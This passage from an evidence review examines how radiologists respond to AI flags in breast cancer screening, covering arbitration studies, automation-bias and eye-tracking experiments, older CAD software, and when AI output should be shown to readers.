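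The arbiters also knew how many colleagues had examined the images and found nothing. There were two when only the AI had flagged the case, and one when a single radiologist had. The first ScreenTrustCAD paper suggests that this made arbiters less inclined to recall the woman. Arbiters can reasonably count a colleague's all-clear as evidence, but the colleague may have overlooked the area the AI marked, in which case the all-clear is weak evidence about that area.

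Another possibility, which the researchers raise, is that the AI's findings were harder for a radiologist to see. If so, the arbiters were judging the images rather than the source of the opinion.

The results do not show what happened to the women who were sent home. The arbiters dismissed 1,800 cases that only the AI had flagged and 1,595 that only one radiologist had flagged. None of these women had a biopsy, so the table leaves out any cancers they had. The researchers planned to compare interval cancers in the two groups, which will be much more informative than the recall rates. If the women dismissed after an AI flag go on to have clearly more cancers in the places it marked, the arbiters dismissed too many of its flags.

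By a rough estimate, most of the 1,800 dismissals will probably prove right. If the women in ScreenTrustCAD developed interval cancers at the same rate as MASAI's control arm, about 97 would have one. If the Stockholm AI flagged a quarter of those cancers, as Google's did in Britain, it would have flagged about 24, or at most 1.3% of the dismissed cases. That is too few to justify recalling every woman the AI flags, but enough to make it worth finding out which flags to take more seriously.

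The AI's all-clears deserve as much attention as its flags. Arbiters recalled 623 women whom the AI had not flagged, almost half of all recalls, and 18 of them had cancer. That is about 35 recalls for each cancer, compared with three to four when the AI had flagged the case. Arbiters could have spared many healthy women a recall by giving more weight to the AI's all-clears, though clearing all 623 would have delayed diagnosis for the 18 with cancer.

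### Derby: one recall from 1,135 flags

Reviewers at a British screening unit dismissed nearly every case that only the AI had flagged. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* describes the trial run in Derby, where radiologists used a commercial AI as a third reader on nearly 10,000 mammograms. The AI flagged 1,135 cases that the human readers had not. The unit recalled one of these women, and she did not have cancer. The readers flagged 139 cases that the AI had not, and eight of these were cancers.

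The Derby radiologists concluded that the AI found no cancers that they had missed and was not accurate enough for the NHS programme. The eight cancers it missed count against its accuracy. The claim that it found no extra cancers is weaker, because the unit recalled only one of the 1,135 women flagged and so had almost no chance of discovering that a flag was right. Reviewers in Aberdeen recalled 55 of 1,345 women after the same kind of flag, and 11 had cancer. The Derby AI may have been worse, or its reviewers may have been harder to persuade. Only later diagnoses among the 1,134 women who were not recalled could show which.

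The Derby team also blamed the number of flags on the AI's failure to use earlier mammograms, the same complaint the London arbiters made.

### Telling the second reader that an AI read first

In London and Stockholm, the arbiters always knew which opinion was the AI's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) hid this information from arbiters at a hospital in Strasbourg to find out whether it matters.

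The researchers used an enriched test set of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either one of five radiologists or an AI called Breast-SlimView. Four other radiologists each read all 220 cases as the second reader. They saw the first reader's boxes, could accept, remove or add to them, and had the final say. A random half of the cases were labelled to show whether the first reader was an AI or a person. All the boxes looked the same, so without the label the second readers could not easily tell which it was. With four second readers and each breast judged separately, there were 1,760 paired readings.

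The paper's abstract wrongly lists a sensitivity of 85.2% and a specificity of 79.5% as the AI's own results. According to the body of the paper, those are the final results after a radiologist had corrected the AI's reading.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 83.6% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Radiologist first readers alone, on average | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Final decision, AI read first | 85.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
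| Final decision, radiologist read first | 90.7% | 83.6% | 85.0% |

The AI alone therefore raised considerably more false alarms than the abstract suggests. The second readers removed many of them, but not enough to make up the difference.

Arbiters were, however, more willing to correct the AI than a colleague. Sossavi and colleagues used a statistical model to compare cases first read by the AI with cases first read by a radiologist, adjusting for whether the first reader was right. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI (2.14 times in the results, 2.05 in the abstract). Most of this difference came from removing false alarms.

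That could be healthy scepticism, or the AI's mistakes could have been easier to spot. Second readers removed 63% of its false marks on large calcium deposits, which are usually harmless and easy to recognise, but only 21% of those on benign masses. The model accounts for whether the first reader was wrong, but not for how obvious the error was.

Telling second readers who had read first also led them to correct errors more often, in 19.1% of examinations compared with 13.6% when they did not know. The reported statistics fit a comparison of 440 examinations with 440, which is every examination in the study, including those that a radiologist had read first. The figures therefore don't show how much of the increase came from naming the AI, although the abstract presents it as the effect of learning that the first reader was an AI.

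Even so, the result gives some support to disclosure. The second readers had received a page on the AI's accuracy and typical mistakes, which they could use only if they knew when they were looking at its work.

### Correct flags that second readers threw out

In 13 readings, the Strasbourg second readers also dismissed a cancer that the AI had marked, but they never dismissed a correct mark from a radiologist.

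Seven of these 13 dismissals came when the second reader knew the flag's source, and six came when it was hidden. If distrust of AI were the cause, most should have come when the reader knew. The numbers are tiny, and some of the 13 may be the same cancer dismissed by different readers, but they give no sign that hiding the source would have saved the AI's correct flags. The cancers were mostly small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. In the paper's two illustrated examples, the marks made it hard to pick out a single clear finding. One case had a false mark on the other breast, and the second had marks on both breasts.

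The dismissals lowered sensitivity in the AI-first readings by about 7 percentage points. Without them, the final sensitivity would have been about 92%, slightly above the 90.7% that second readers reached when reading after a radiologist.

None of these percentages would apply to ordinary screening. More than a third of the women had cancer, the second readers had no earlier mammograms to compare, and the researchers estimate that 17% to 21% of women would be recalled if mammograms were read this way in a real programme. The comparison between AI and human first readers is more dependable, because cases were randomly assigned to one or the other.

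### What would help a correct flag survive

An AI second reader must first mark the cancer in the right place. Among the cancers that arbiters dismissed in London, the largest group were those the AI had marked in the wrong position. In Stockholm, every cancer that arbiters accepted when only the AI had flagged it was accurately outlined. Developers should therefore train and test an AI on locating the cancer, and should not count a flag as a success if it identifies the right woman but marks the wrong place.

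Removing unnecessary marks should help too, because an arbiter who has just dismissed 20 of them is poorly prepared to recognise one that shows cancer. Marks on calcium deposits are the obvious place to start. They were the London arbiters' main complaint about the AI's marks, and in the German study described earlier, none of the lower-scoring flags for calcium alone was cancer.

Having the AI compare each mammogram with earlier ones would probably do the most to change arbiters' minds, because they already use earlier images to overrule it. The AI could then stop flagging findings that have not changed. When it did flag something, it could show the arbiter the same area from three years before. No study has yet tested whether this would lead arbiters to recall the women whose cancers they now dismiss.

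An arbiter needs a reason to look again at a place where one or two colleagues have seen nothing. Stockholm's arbiters had the AI's score and still dismissed 95% of the cases that only the AI had flagged, so a score is not enough by itself. Warren and colleagues suggest showing what kind of abnormality the AI has found, alongside its confidence in each mark. A description such as "a small mass, not present in 2023" gives an arbiter more to check than a box alone.

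Arbiters will still dismiss some correct flags, because the cancer is not yet visible to a person. Warren and colleagues mention that programmes could offer certain women an earlier screen or a different kind of scan, which would give arbiters an option between recalling a woman and leaving her next screen for three years. In London, offering this to everyone whose AI flag the arbiters dismissed would have included about 5% of the women screened, and roughly one in 26 of those women later turned out to have cancer.

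## How AI advice on the screen changes what radiologists see and decide

In London and Stockholm, at least one person had read each mammogram without AI before the arbiters saw the AI's marks. Decision support removes that unaided first reading, so the AI's advice can change where radiologists look as well as what they decide. In experiments built around AI errors, radiologists missed many cancers they could have found alone. In other studies, radiologists using similar software read more accurately than before. These results can both be true because the effect depends on how often the AI is wrong and how readily the radiologists flagged cases before seeing its advice.

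### Acting on a false flag and missing an unmarked cancer

Automation bias can lead a radiologist to recall a healthy woman because the AI flagged harmless tissue, or to clear a woman with cancer because the AI left her tumour unmarked. Further tests usually correct a mistaken recall within weeks, but a missed cancer may stay hidden until the next screen or until the woman finds a lump.

Radiologists can also correct the AI more easily when it raises a false flag than when it misses a tumour, because a flag gives them a specific place to check. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias seems to be strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. People are also least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. A good mammography AI is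 generally reliable and leaves most mammograms unmarked, so radiologists using one are at risk of overlooking the tumours it misses.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described automation bias in aviation. Laboratory experiments with mammograms have since produced it too. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, correct marks helped people find cancers, but people missed many cancers when the mark was wrong or absent, and wrong marks also led to more false alarms.

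### Following a wrong category

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment with radiologists. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI product was helping them, but the researchers had simulated it. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

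| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, still got more than half of these cases wrong.

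The drop from about 80% to 20% overstates the harm of wrong suggestions because it compares them with right suggestions rather than with reading unaided. If an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly without help, the right suggestions raised accuracy by 20 points and the wrong ones lowered it by 40.

If the percentages in the table apply to the 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of them correctly overall and the very experienced ones about 71%, while the simulated AI was right on 70%. The inexperienced radiologists would have done better by copying the AI every time, because they followed many of its errors and also overruled some of its correct suggestions.

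Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a BI-RADS category (the false-flag error). But not every wrong category would change a woman's care, because BI-RADS 1 (a negative mammogram) and BI-RADS 2 (a harmless finding) both lead back to routine screening.

A more recent experiment in Milan used subtler errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how Filippo Pesapane and colleagues shifted 30% of a real AI's recommendations by one category without telling the six radiologists using it. When the radiologists saw the advice first, they followed it in 65 of 180 altered readings (36%). They might have chosen the wrong category in some of those 65 readings anyway, since neighbouring categories are easy to confuse.

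The Milan team also showed radiologists the AI's advice after they had read a case alone. In 61 of 180 readings (34%), the radiologists replaced a correct first opinion with the AI's wrong one. This is clearer evidence of harm, because they had the right answer before seeing the advice. Reading first did not, in itself, protect them much.

In both experiments, the AI made errors far more often than it would in a working programme. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how many women wrong advice would affect, but they don't necessarily exaggerate how much each error influences radiologists. Radiologists who saw an AI fail several times a session might well trust it less than those who saw it fail once a month.

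### Cancers the software left unmarked

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used real AI software and the mistakes it actually made. Ten NHS readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with Lunit's software, which marked every region it scored at least 10 out of 100. An eye tracker followed their gaze in both rounds.

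The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 of them and marked something harmless in another 14. It was right about the rest, 26 with cancer and 6 without.

The AI missed 14 cancers. A typical reader found 10 of them without AI but only five or six with it, a fall in median sensitivity from 71% to 39%.

On the 14 false alarms, the readers' median specificity improved from 21% to 39%, so they wanted to recall fewer healthy women even though the AI had marked each woman's mammogram. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives an example that suggests why. The AI placed three marks on a normal mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had wanted to recall this woman when they read alone, but only two did after seeing the marks.

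A score of 10 or 35 out of 100 is a weak warning, and a reader who was already worried may take it as reassurance. When Al-Bazzaz and colleagues tested the same company's software, they counted a case as flagged only if it scored 40 or more. Some of the false alarms in Taib's set would count as all-clears under that threshold. We can therefore learn little from Taib's result about how readers respond to a false alarm with a score of 90.

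### Did the readers look less, or decide differently?

The eye tracker picked up small changes. On cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) a second instead of 0.47. On false alarms, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. (AuntMinnie's article reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but Taib and colleagues' abstract reports them for the false alarms.) *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers interpret the first change as less effort spent searching.

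Less searching is unlikely to explain all of the missed cancers. The drop amounts to about one fewer fixation in a 30-second reading, yet the readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had found before. A reader can also miss a tumour by looking straight at it and judging it harmless. Many of these readers probably saw the same faint shadow as before and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

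Everyone read without AI first, so the AI's effect can't be separated from any other change between the rounds. Both main results are consistent with fewer recalls. If the readers had simply become stricter by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms even without the AI.

The researchers told Hall's outlet that gaze changed only when the AI's suggestion was false. This counts against a general change of habit, which should have affected gaze in the other cases too. Randomly assigning half the readers to start with the AI would have settled the question.

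The size of the effect is uncertain for other reasons. There were only 14 missed cancers, so each one changes the result by seven percentage points. The readers had found 71% of these cancers on their own, so good readers could usually see them. The healthy women in the false-alarm group must have had very suspicious-looking mammograms, because the readers on their own had wanted to recall nearly four in five of them, while ordinary programmes recall a few in a hundred of the women they screen. The readers also had little experience with AI, and the study covered only one company's product.

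The 32-point fall is good evidence that experienced readers can miss visible cancers when the software doesn't mark them, but much weaker evidence of how often that would happen in a screening unit.

Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. They add that this should not mean more marks, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. Lowering the threshold of a given piece of software to miss fewer cancers also produces more marks, so achieving both aims requires a better model.

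### A narrower search can also help

In a Dutch eye-tracking study, radiologists also searched less of the breast when they had AI support, but they did better overall. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 screening radiologists on 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer.

| | Without AI | With AI |
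|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Time before first looking at the cancer | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

The area under the curve is the chance that radiologists rate a random case with cancer as more suspicious than a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This measure clearly improved. The gains in sensitivity and specificity could be due to chance, although the gain in sensitivity was close to statistically significant. The evidence is therefore stronger that radiologists got better at ranking cases by suspicion than that they got better at deciding whom to recall.

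The last two rows show that radiologists did not reach the cancer any sooner with the AI but spent a second longer on it, which may be how the AI helped. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Jessie Gommers says that high scores prompted radiologists to look again more carefully, while low scores probably reassured them and let them move on. This fits the idea that the AI changes how radiologists judge what they see at least as much as where they look.

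The two eye-tracking experiments therefore conflict less than their main findings suggest. In both, radiologists searched less when the AI gave them a reason to. Taib and colleagues looked separately at cases where the AI was wrong. The Dutch averages cover every case, and the AI was presumably right about most of them. A gain in the average doesn't rule out losses on the cancers that the AI missed.

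### Pulled towards the AI's threshold

The Swedish experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues shows most clearly that the effect of AI advice depends on how the radiologists read without it. Three radiologists first reread old mammograms without AI and flagged far more cases than the original screeners had. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with AI marks and scores. In both rounds, two of them read each case, and a consensus discussion settled which women to recall.

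| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone, before any discussion | 69% | 96% |

With AI, the radiologists' results fell between their own earlier results and the AI's. They raised 53 false alarms instead of 124, but found 284 cancers instead of 307. They missed 39 cancers they had found before and found 16 they had previously missed, a net loss of 23.

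Radiologists switched from flagging a case to clearing it 168 times and from clearing to flagging only 6 times, counting each radiologist's reading separately. Of the 168 switches to clearing, 111 were on healthy cases and 57 were on cases with cancer.

The radiologists dropped flags on faint signs more readily than on obvious ones. The first readers dropped 8% of their flags on calcium deposits but 29% of those on architectural distortion, where tissue looks pulled out of shape without a clear mass. The lost cancers were also mostly small. The radiologists found 15 fewer invasive cancers measuring up to 15 mm across and 6 fewer larger ones.

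Whether this counts as harm depends on the comparison. The AI's threshold was suited to ordinary screening, where few women have cancer. The radiologists were reading a set in which half the women had cancer, and they were flagging a third of the healthy ones. The AI moved their decisions closer to the standards of ordinary screening. The original screeners had found fewer cancers than the AI would have flagged, so the same software might have led them to flag more women, with higher sensitivity.

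Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this shift in threshold from a general rise in mistakes caused by trusting wrong advice. They think the shift could be useful because it could make radiologists who recall too many or too few women more alike. That would help a single reader, but in double reading it would also make the two readers more likely to share an error.

The same effect could explain much of Taib's result. Those readers also flagged a very high share of healthy women at first and became less willing to recall after seeing the scores. Both experiments used Lunit's software and had radiologists read without AI first, so they share that weakness too.

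The Swedish radiologists' mean reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds with AI, though some of that drop may have come from practice. The Dutch radiologists, however, took slightly longer with AI.

### General radiologists gain more than specialists

A week after *Radiology* published the full paper on Taib's experiment, it published a much larger American study with an encouraging result. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that Matthew McCabe and colleagues studied 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists who used an AI system from DeepHealth. *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026) reports that the study included more than 577,000 mammograms from 109 sites.

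The general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations, about the same as the 4.76 that specialists achieved with the system. Their recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.40%, or roughly 11 more recalls for each additional cancer detected, which is fewer recalls per cancer than usual for them. The specialists' detection rate did not change significantly.

This was ordinary clinical work with real consequences for patients, so it is more relevant to practice than a test set. But besides marking images, the AI was used to select cases for further review. When a radiologist cleared a case that the AI had flagged as suspicious, the case could go to another expert in what DeepHealth calls a Safeguard Review. Part of the gain may therefore have come from a second person looking at selected cases, as in Aberdeen's GEMINI study. The researchers also acknowledge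 that knowing about this review may have affected which patients the radiologists recalled.

The study also lacked data on interval cancers, so it could measure how many cancers the AI helped radiologists find, but not how many they missed because the AI had left them unmarked. McCabe works for DeepHealth, which sells the system.

A simple explanation for much of the difference between the two July studies is that Taib's main figures cover only the cases the AI got wrong, while McCabe's cover all cases, with an extra human check added. Pesapane, who led the Milan experiment, argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the person reading beside the AI explains the difference.

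Still, the effect of AI advice clearly depends on the reader. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore read 500 mammograms without AI and then with it. Sensitivity rose from 55.4% to 64.1% among senior trainees and from 56.9% to 61.6% among junior ones. Consultants went from 68.5% to 70.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. False alarms did not increase in any group.

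The AI in that study ranked cases more accurately than the trainees did, so following it usually helped them. In Dratsch's experiment, following the AI hurt inexperienced radiologists most. The same willingness to defer can produce both results, so a large average improvement among trainees is not evidence that they can spot the AI's mistakes.

Years of experience only partly explain how much radiologists gain from AI advice. McCabe's general radiologists gained more than the specialists, even though they had a median of 19 years' experience compared with the specialists' 11. This was probably because they had specialised less in breast imaging.

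### How much must radiologists gain to break even?

AI support finds more cancers overall only if the gains on cancers it marks outweigh the losses on those it misses. Suppose the AI misses a share m of all cancers, and radiologists' sensitivity on those falls by 32 percentage points, as in Taib's experiment. If their sensitivity on the other cancers rises by g, they find more cancers overall when:

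(1 − m)·g > 0.32·m, or g > 0.32·m/(1 − m)

If 100 women have cancer and the AI misses 15 of them, radiologists using it will miss 32% of those 15, or 4.8 cancers, that they would otherwise have found. To make up for that, they must find 4.8 more cancers among the other 85 women, which would raise their detection rate in that group by 5.6 percentage points.

| Share of cancers the AI misses | Gain needed on the other cancers |
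|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 3.6 points |
| 15% | 5.6 points |
| 30% | 13.7 points |

The required gain rises quickly, but radiologists have limited room to improve because the cancers an AI marks tend to be ones that people find easily too. If radiologists already catch 90% of them, they would have to cut their misses by more than half to gain 5.6 percentage points, and they could not gain 13.7.

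The Swedish experiment offers a rough check. At its threshold of 40, the AI failed to flag 118 of the 379 cancers, or 31%. If all 39 cancers that the radiologists lost were in this group, their sensitivity on it fell by 33 points, almost exactly Taib's figure. If the 16 they gained were all among the 261 flagged cancers, their sensitivity on those rose by 6 points, but it would have had to rise by 15 to offset the losses.

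This calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast, because effects measured in test sets may not carry over to screening. Taib's readers could lose 32 points only because, reading alone, they had found so many of the cancers the AI missed. In screening, radiologists often miss the same cancers as the AI. If they would find only 40% of the AI's missed cancers alone, the same proportional loss would be 18 points, and with m at 15% the gain needed would fall to 3.2 points.

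The loss could also be larger than in the experiment. As an AI improves, it misses fewer cancers, but radiologists who rarely see it fail may check less carefully. They would then overlook a larger share of those it does miss.

Results from working programmes are better evidence of whether AI advice helps radiologists find more cancers than it causes them to miss. In MASAI, sensitivity was higher in the arm where radiologists could see the AI's scores and marks, so any cancers missed through automation bias were fewer than the extra cancers found. But even when the overall result is favourable, radiologists can miss cancers in some women that they would have found without the AI.

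### What happened with older detection software

Before today's AI, American radiologists relied on computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. By 2016, more than 92% of American imaging facilities had it, according to UCLA Health.

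Evidence about CAD's effects came after much of this growth. In 2007, Fenton, Taplin, Carney and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on what happened when clinics adopted CAD. Their data covered 43 facilities and 429,345 mammograms, according to Imaging Technology News (2007). The detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, while specificity fell and biopsies became more common. Overall accuracy, measured by the area under the curve, was lower with CAD (0.871) than without it (0.919).

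Computer-aided detection (CAD) did not improve radiologists' accuracy even on digital mammograms. Across 66 American facilities between 2003 and 2009, radiologists read 495,818 digital mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance, and specificity was almost identical.

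Among the 107 radiologists who used CAD for only some of their mammograms, sensitivity was significantly lower with it. This is weak evidence of automation bias, because these radiologists used CAD for nearly nine in ten of their mammograms, and the few they read without it may have differed in ways the analysis did not capture.

An English randomised trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), had more favourable results. One reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers, and two readers without it found 199. The recall rate was 3.9% with CAD, compared with 3.4% without it. CAD could evidently help in some settings, so the American results may be partly due to how radiologists used it.

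CAD was costing more than $400 million a year by 2018, when Medicare stopped paying separately for it. In a 2022 editorial that UCLA Health describes, Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee warned against adopting AI the way CAD had been adopted and argued that Medicare should tie payment to better patient outcomes. Lee later worked on McCabe's study.

Much of CAD's technical weakness does not apply to current AI. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, a British study of mammograms from 1996, the software put at least one mark on 64% of cases. Radiologists using CAD constantly had to dismiss marks, and the false alarms could easily cancel out any benefit from the correct marks. In the London study, Google's AI put no marks on the mammograms of 93% of the women who did not have cancer.

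The British readers were more likely to recall women whose mammograms CAD had marked, whether or not the women had cancer. This doesn't prove that the marks influenced them, because tissue that software marks often looks suspicious to people too. Pesapane and colleagues argue that relying too much on CAD's marks may have contributed more to its failure than is usually thought, and that the same could happen with AI.

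Better software makes one part of that problem worse. Software that marks nearly two-thirds of cases is so unreliable that radiologists have little reason to trust it, whether or not it marks a case. When a system is usually right and leaves most healthy women unmarked, the absence of a mark is real evidence that a woman is healthy. Radiologists would be wrong to ignore that evidence, but if they rely on it too much, they are more likely to miss the cancers that the AI missed.

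The evidence is also better than it was for CAD, though the improvement is uneven. MASAI provides randomised results for one combination of triage and decision support in a European programme. American clinics still rely mainly on observational studies such as McCabe's. These can show that detection rose after AI was introduced, but without data on interval cancers they cannot measure how many tumours radiologists missed because the AI did not flag them.

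## What the AI should show, when, and how it should express uncertainty

Radiologists who use AI can miss cancers because the software did not mark them. Programmes can reduce that harm by choosing when readers see the AI's output, which regions the software marks, and how it expresses uncertainty. Much of the evidence on these choices comes from outside mammography.

### Before the first decision, after it, or only at arbitration

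A programme can show the AI's output from the start, as MASAI did with its scores. It can wait until the reader has recorded a decision, as PRAIM did with its alerts. Or it can show the output only to arbiters, as the London study did.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared in detail the effects of showing AI output at the start and after a decision. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, while eight recorded provisional answers first. The AI flagged every finding it scored at 60% or more.

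Radiologists who saw the AI from the start reported 20% of the findings that scored just under the 60% flagging threshold and 48% of those that scored just over it. Among radiologists who answered before seeing the AI, the share rose only from 25% to 40%. They hardly changed their answers after seeing it, so most of that rise must reflect real differences between the images. The flag itself explains perhaps half of the 28-point rise among radiologists who saw the AI from the start.

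Early advice made radiologists slightly more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% with early advice and 90% with late advice.

The radiologists who answered first rarely revised their answers, even when they should have. They changed 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. The AI was right 94% of the time and the radiologists 90%, and they disagreed on 11% of findings. Since only one side can be right about whether a finding is present, the AI must have been right in about two-thirds of the disagreements. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of a separate group of radiologists, but Fogliato and colleagues chose the images partly because experts disagreed about them.

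Evidence from breast imaging is mixed on how readily readers revise a first assessment. *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance*, an ultrasound study, found that readers changed their original assessment much less when they revised it than when they read the case afresh with AI. In the Milan mammography experiment, radiologists often gave up a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one. They may have revised more readily than the radiologists in the dog study because they only had to move a rating by one category, while those in the dog study had to reconsider 33 answers per image.

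Letting readers revise their ratings after seeing the AI's output can also help. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, studied ten Romanian trainees who rated 223 breasts on mammograms. Four weeks later, the trainees saw their earlier ratings alongside the AI's output and changed 9.7% of them. Of the breasts that two experts considered suspicious, the trainees rated 72.0% as suspicious before revision and 82.3% after. Nobody reread the cases without AI, so some of the gain may have come from looking twice. The study also measured agreement with experts, not whether the women had cancer.

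Research on other kinds of decisions gives some support for having radiologists decide before they see the AI's advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which making people commit to an answer, or withholding the AI's advice, reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did. It also cites a study of psychiatric risk assessment in which three such methods failed. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) found one study that compared the two orders, in which clinicians did better when they saw the advice first.

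Double reading needs independent opinions as well as accurate ones, and even advice that arrives after readers have decided makes their final answers more alike. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), doctors recorded a diagnosis before seeing the response of AMIE, an AI system. Agreement on the leading diagnosis rose from 66% to 77% after they saw it. A screening programme should therefore keep the decisions that readers made before seeing the AI and use those to decide which cases go to arbitration. If it keeps only the revised decisions, it may lose disagreements that would have led someone to look again.

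### What waiting costs

*Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (2025) argues that the AI saves less time when its findings are delayed. The dog experiment did not find this. Radiologists averaged 189 seconds per image with early advice and 191 with late advice, but their speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference. The European guide *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* cites several studies of chest CT scans in which readers were faster, and performed only slightly worse, when older detection software showed its marks from the start.

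How much the AI slows reading depends on how often it makes the radiologist look again. Software that shows its output after every decision interrupts a thousand readings to help with a few. PRAIM's alerts were rare, so they added little time overall, even though radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net cases. Radiologists may also take an occasional warning about a very suspicious case more seriously than advice on every case.

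Showing the output only to arbiters keeps both first readings independent and does not rely on readers to correct themselves. It works only if an AI flag can send a case to arbitration even when both radiologists have cleared it. This means more cases go to arbitration, and arbiters may still dismiss correct flags. No published experiment appears to have compared all three timings. For double reading, hiding the output until arbitration seems best, because it protects the independence that a second reading is meant to provide. Where only one radiologist reads each case, the closest substitute is to show the output after the radiologist has recorded a decision.

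### False marks and missing marks

A reader has to examine every mark, so cases with many marks take longer to read, as Taib and colleagues found. Frequent false marks also make the correct ones less persuasive.

Older software marked far more healthy women than current systems do. In the British study described earlier, CAD marked nearly two-thirds of cases. At that rate, in a programme with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, fewer than one in 100 marked cases would have cancer, even if the software marked every cancer. About one in eight of the women flagged by Google's AI in London were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months.

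When software fails to mark a cancer, it can mislead readers into missing it, even if the software is poor. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes an older mammography experiment in which readers using CAD recognised 21% of the cancers it had failed to mark, while a separate group working without CAD recognised 46%.

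Bernstein and colleagues' own experiment, an early test of wrong AI advice, used chest X-rays. Six radiologists read 90 images, half of them showing lung cancer, first without AI and then in three sessions with a simulated AI that labelled each image "Normal" or "Abnormal". The label was wrong on 12 images. In one session, a box also outlined the suspicious area on images labelled "Abnormal". The researchers told the radiologists whether the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. They excluded one radiologist from the analysis because that radiologist saw through the cover story.

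| What radiologists saw | Cancers missed when the label wrongly said "Normal" | False alarms when it wrongly said "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Label, kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Label, deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Label and box, kept on file | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The wrong labels clearly did harm, but the differences between the three AI sessions are less certain. Only four cancers had a wrong "Normal" label, giving 20 readings per session, so the apparent benefit of the box is a difference of two or three readings. The session with boxes also always came last, after the radiologists had already seen the images three times. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other cases, leaving radiologists more attention for images without a box.

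### Should the AI ever display "normal"?

A "normal" label may save reading time, as the PRAIM figures from Eisemann and colleagues suggest. But if a person is meant to catch cancers the AI has missed, it makes little sense to tell them beforehand that the case is normal.

The AI's all-clear is more useful at arbitration, after people have formed their own opinions. Telling arbiters how rarely unflagged cases contain cancer could help them avoid some of the unnecessary recalls seen in Stockholm.

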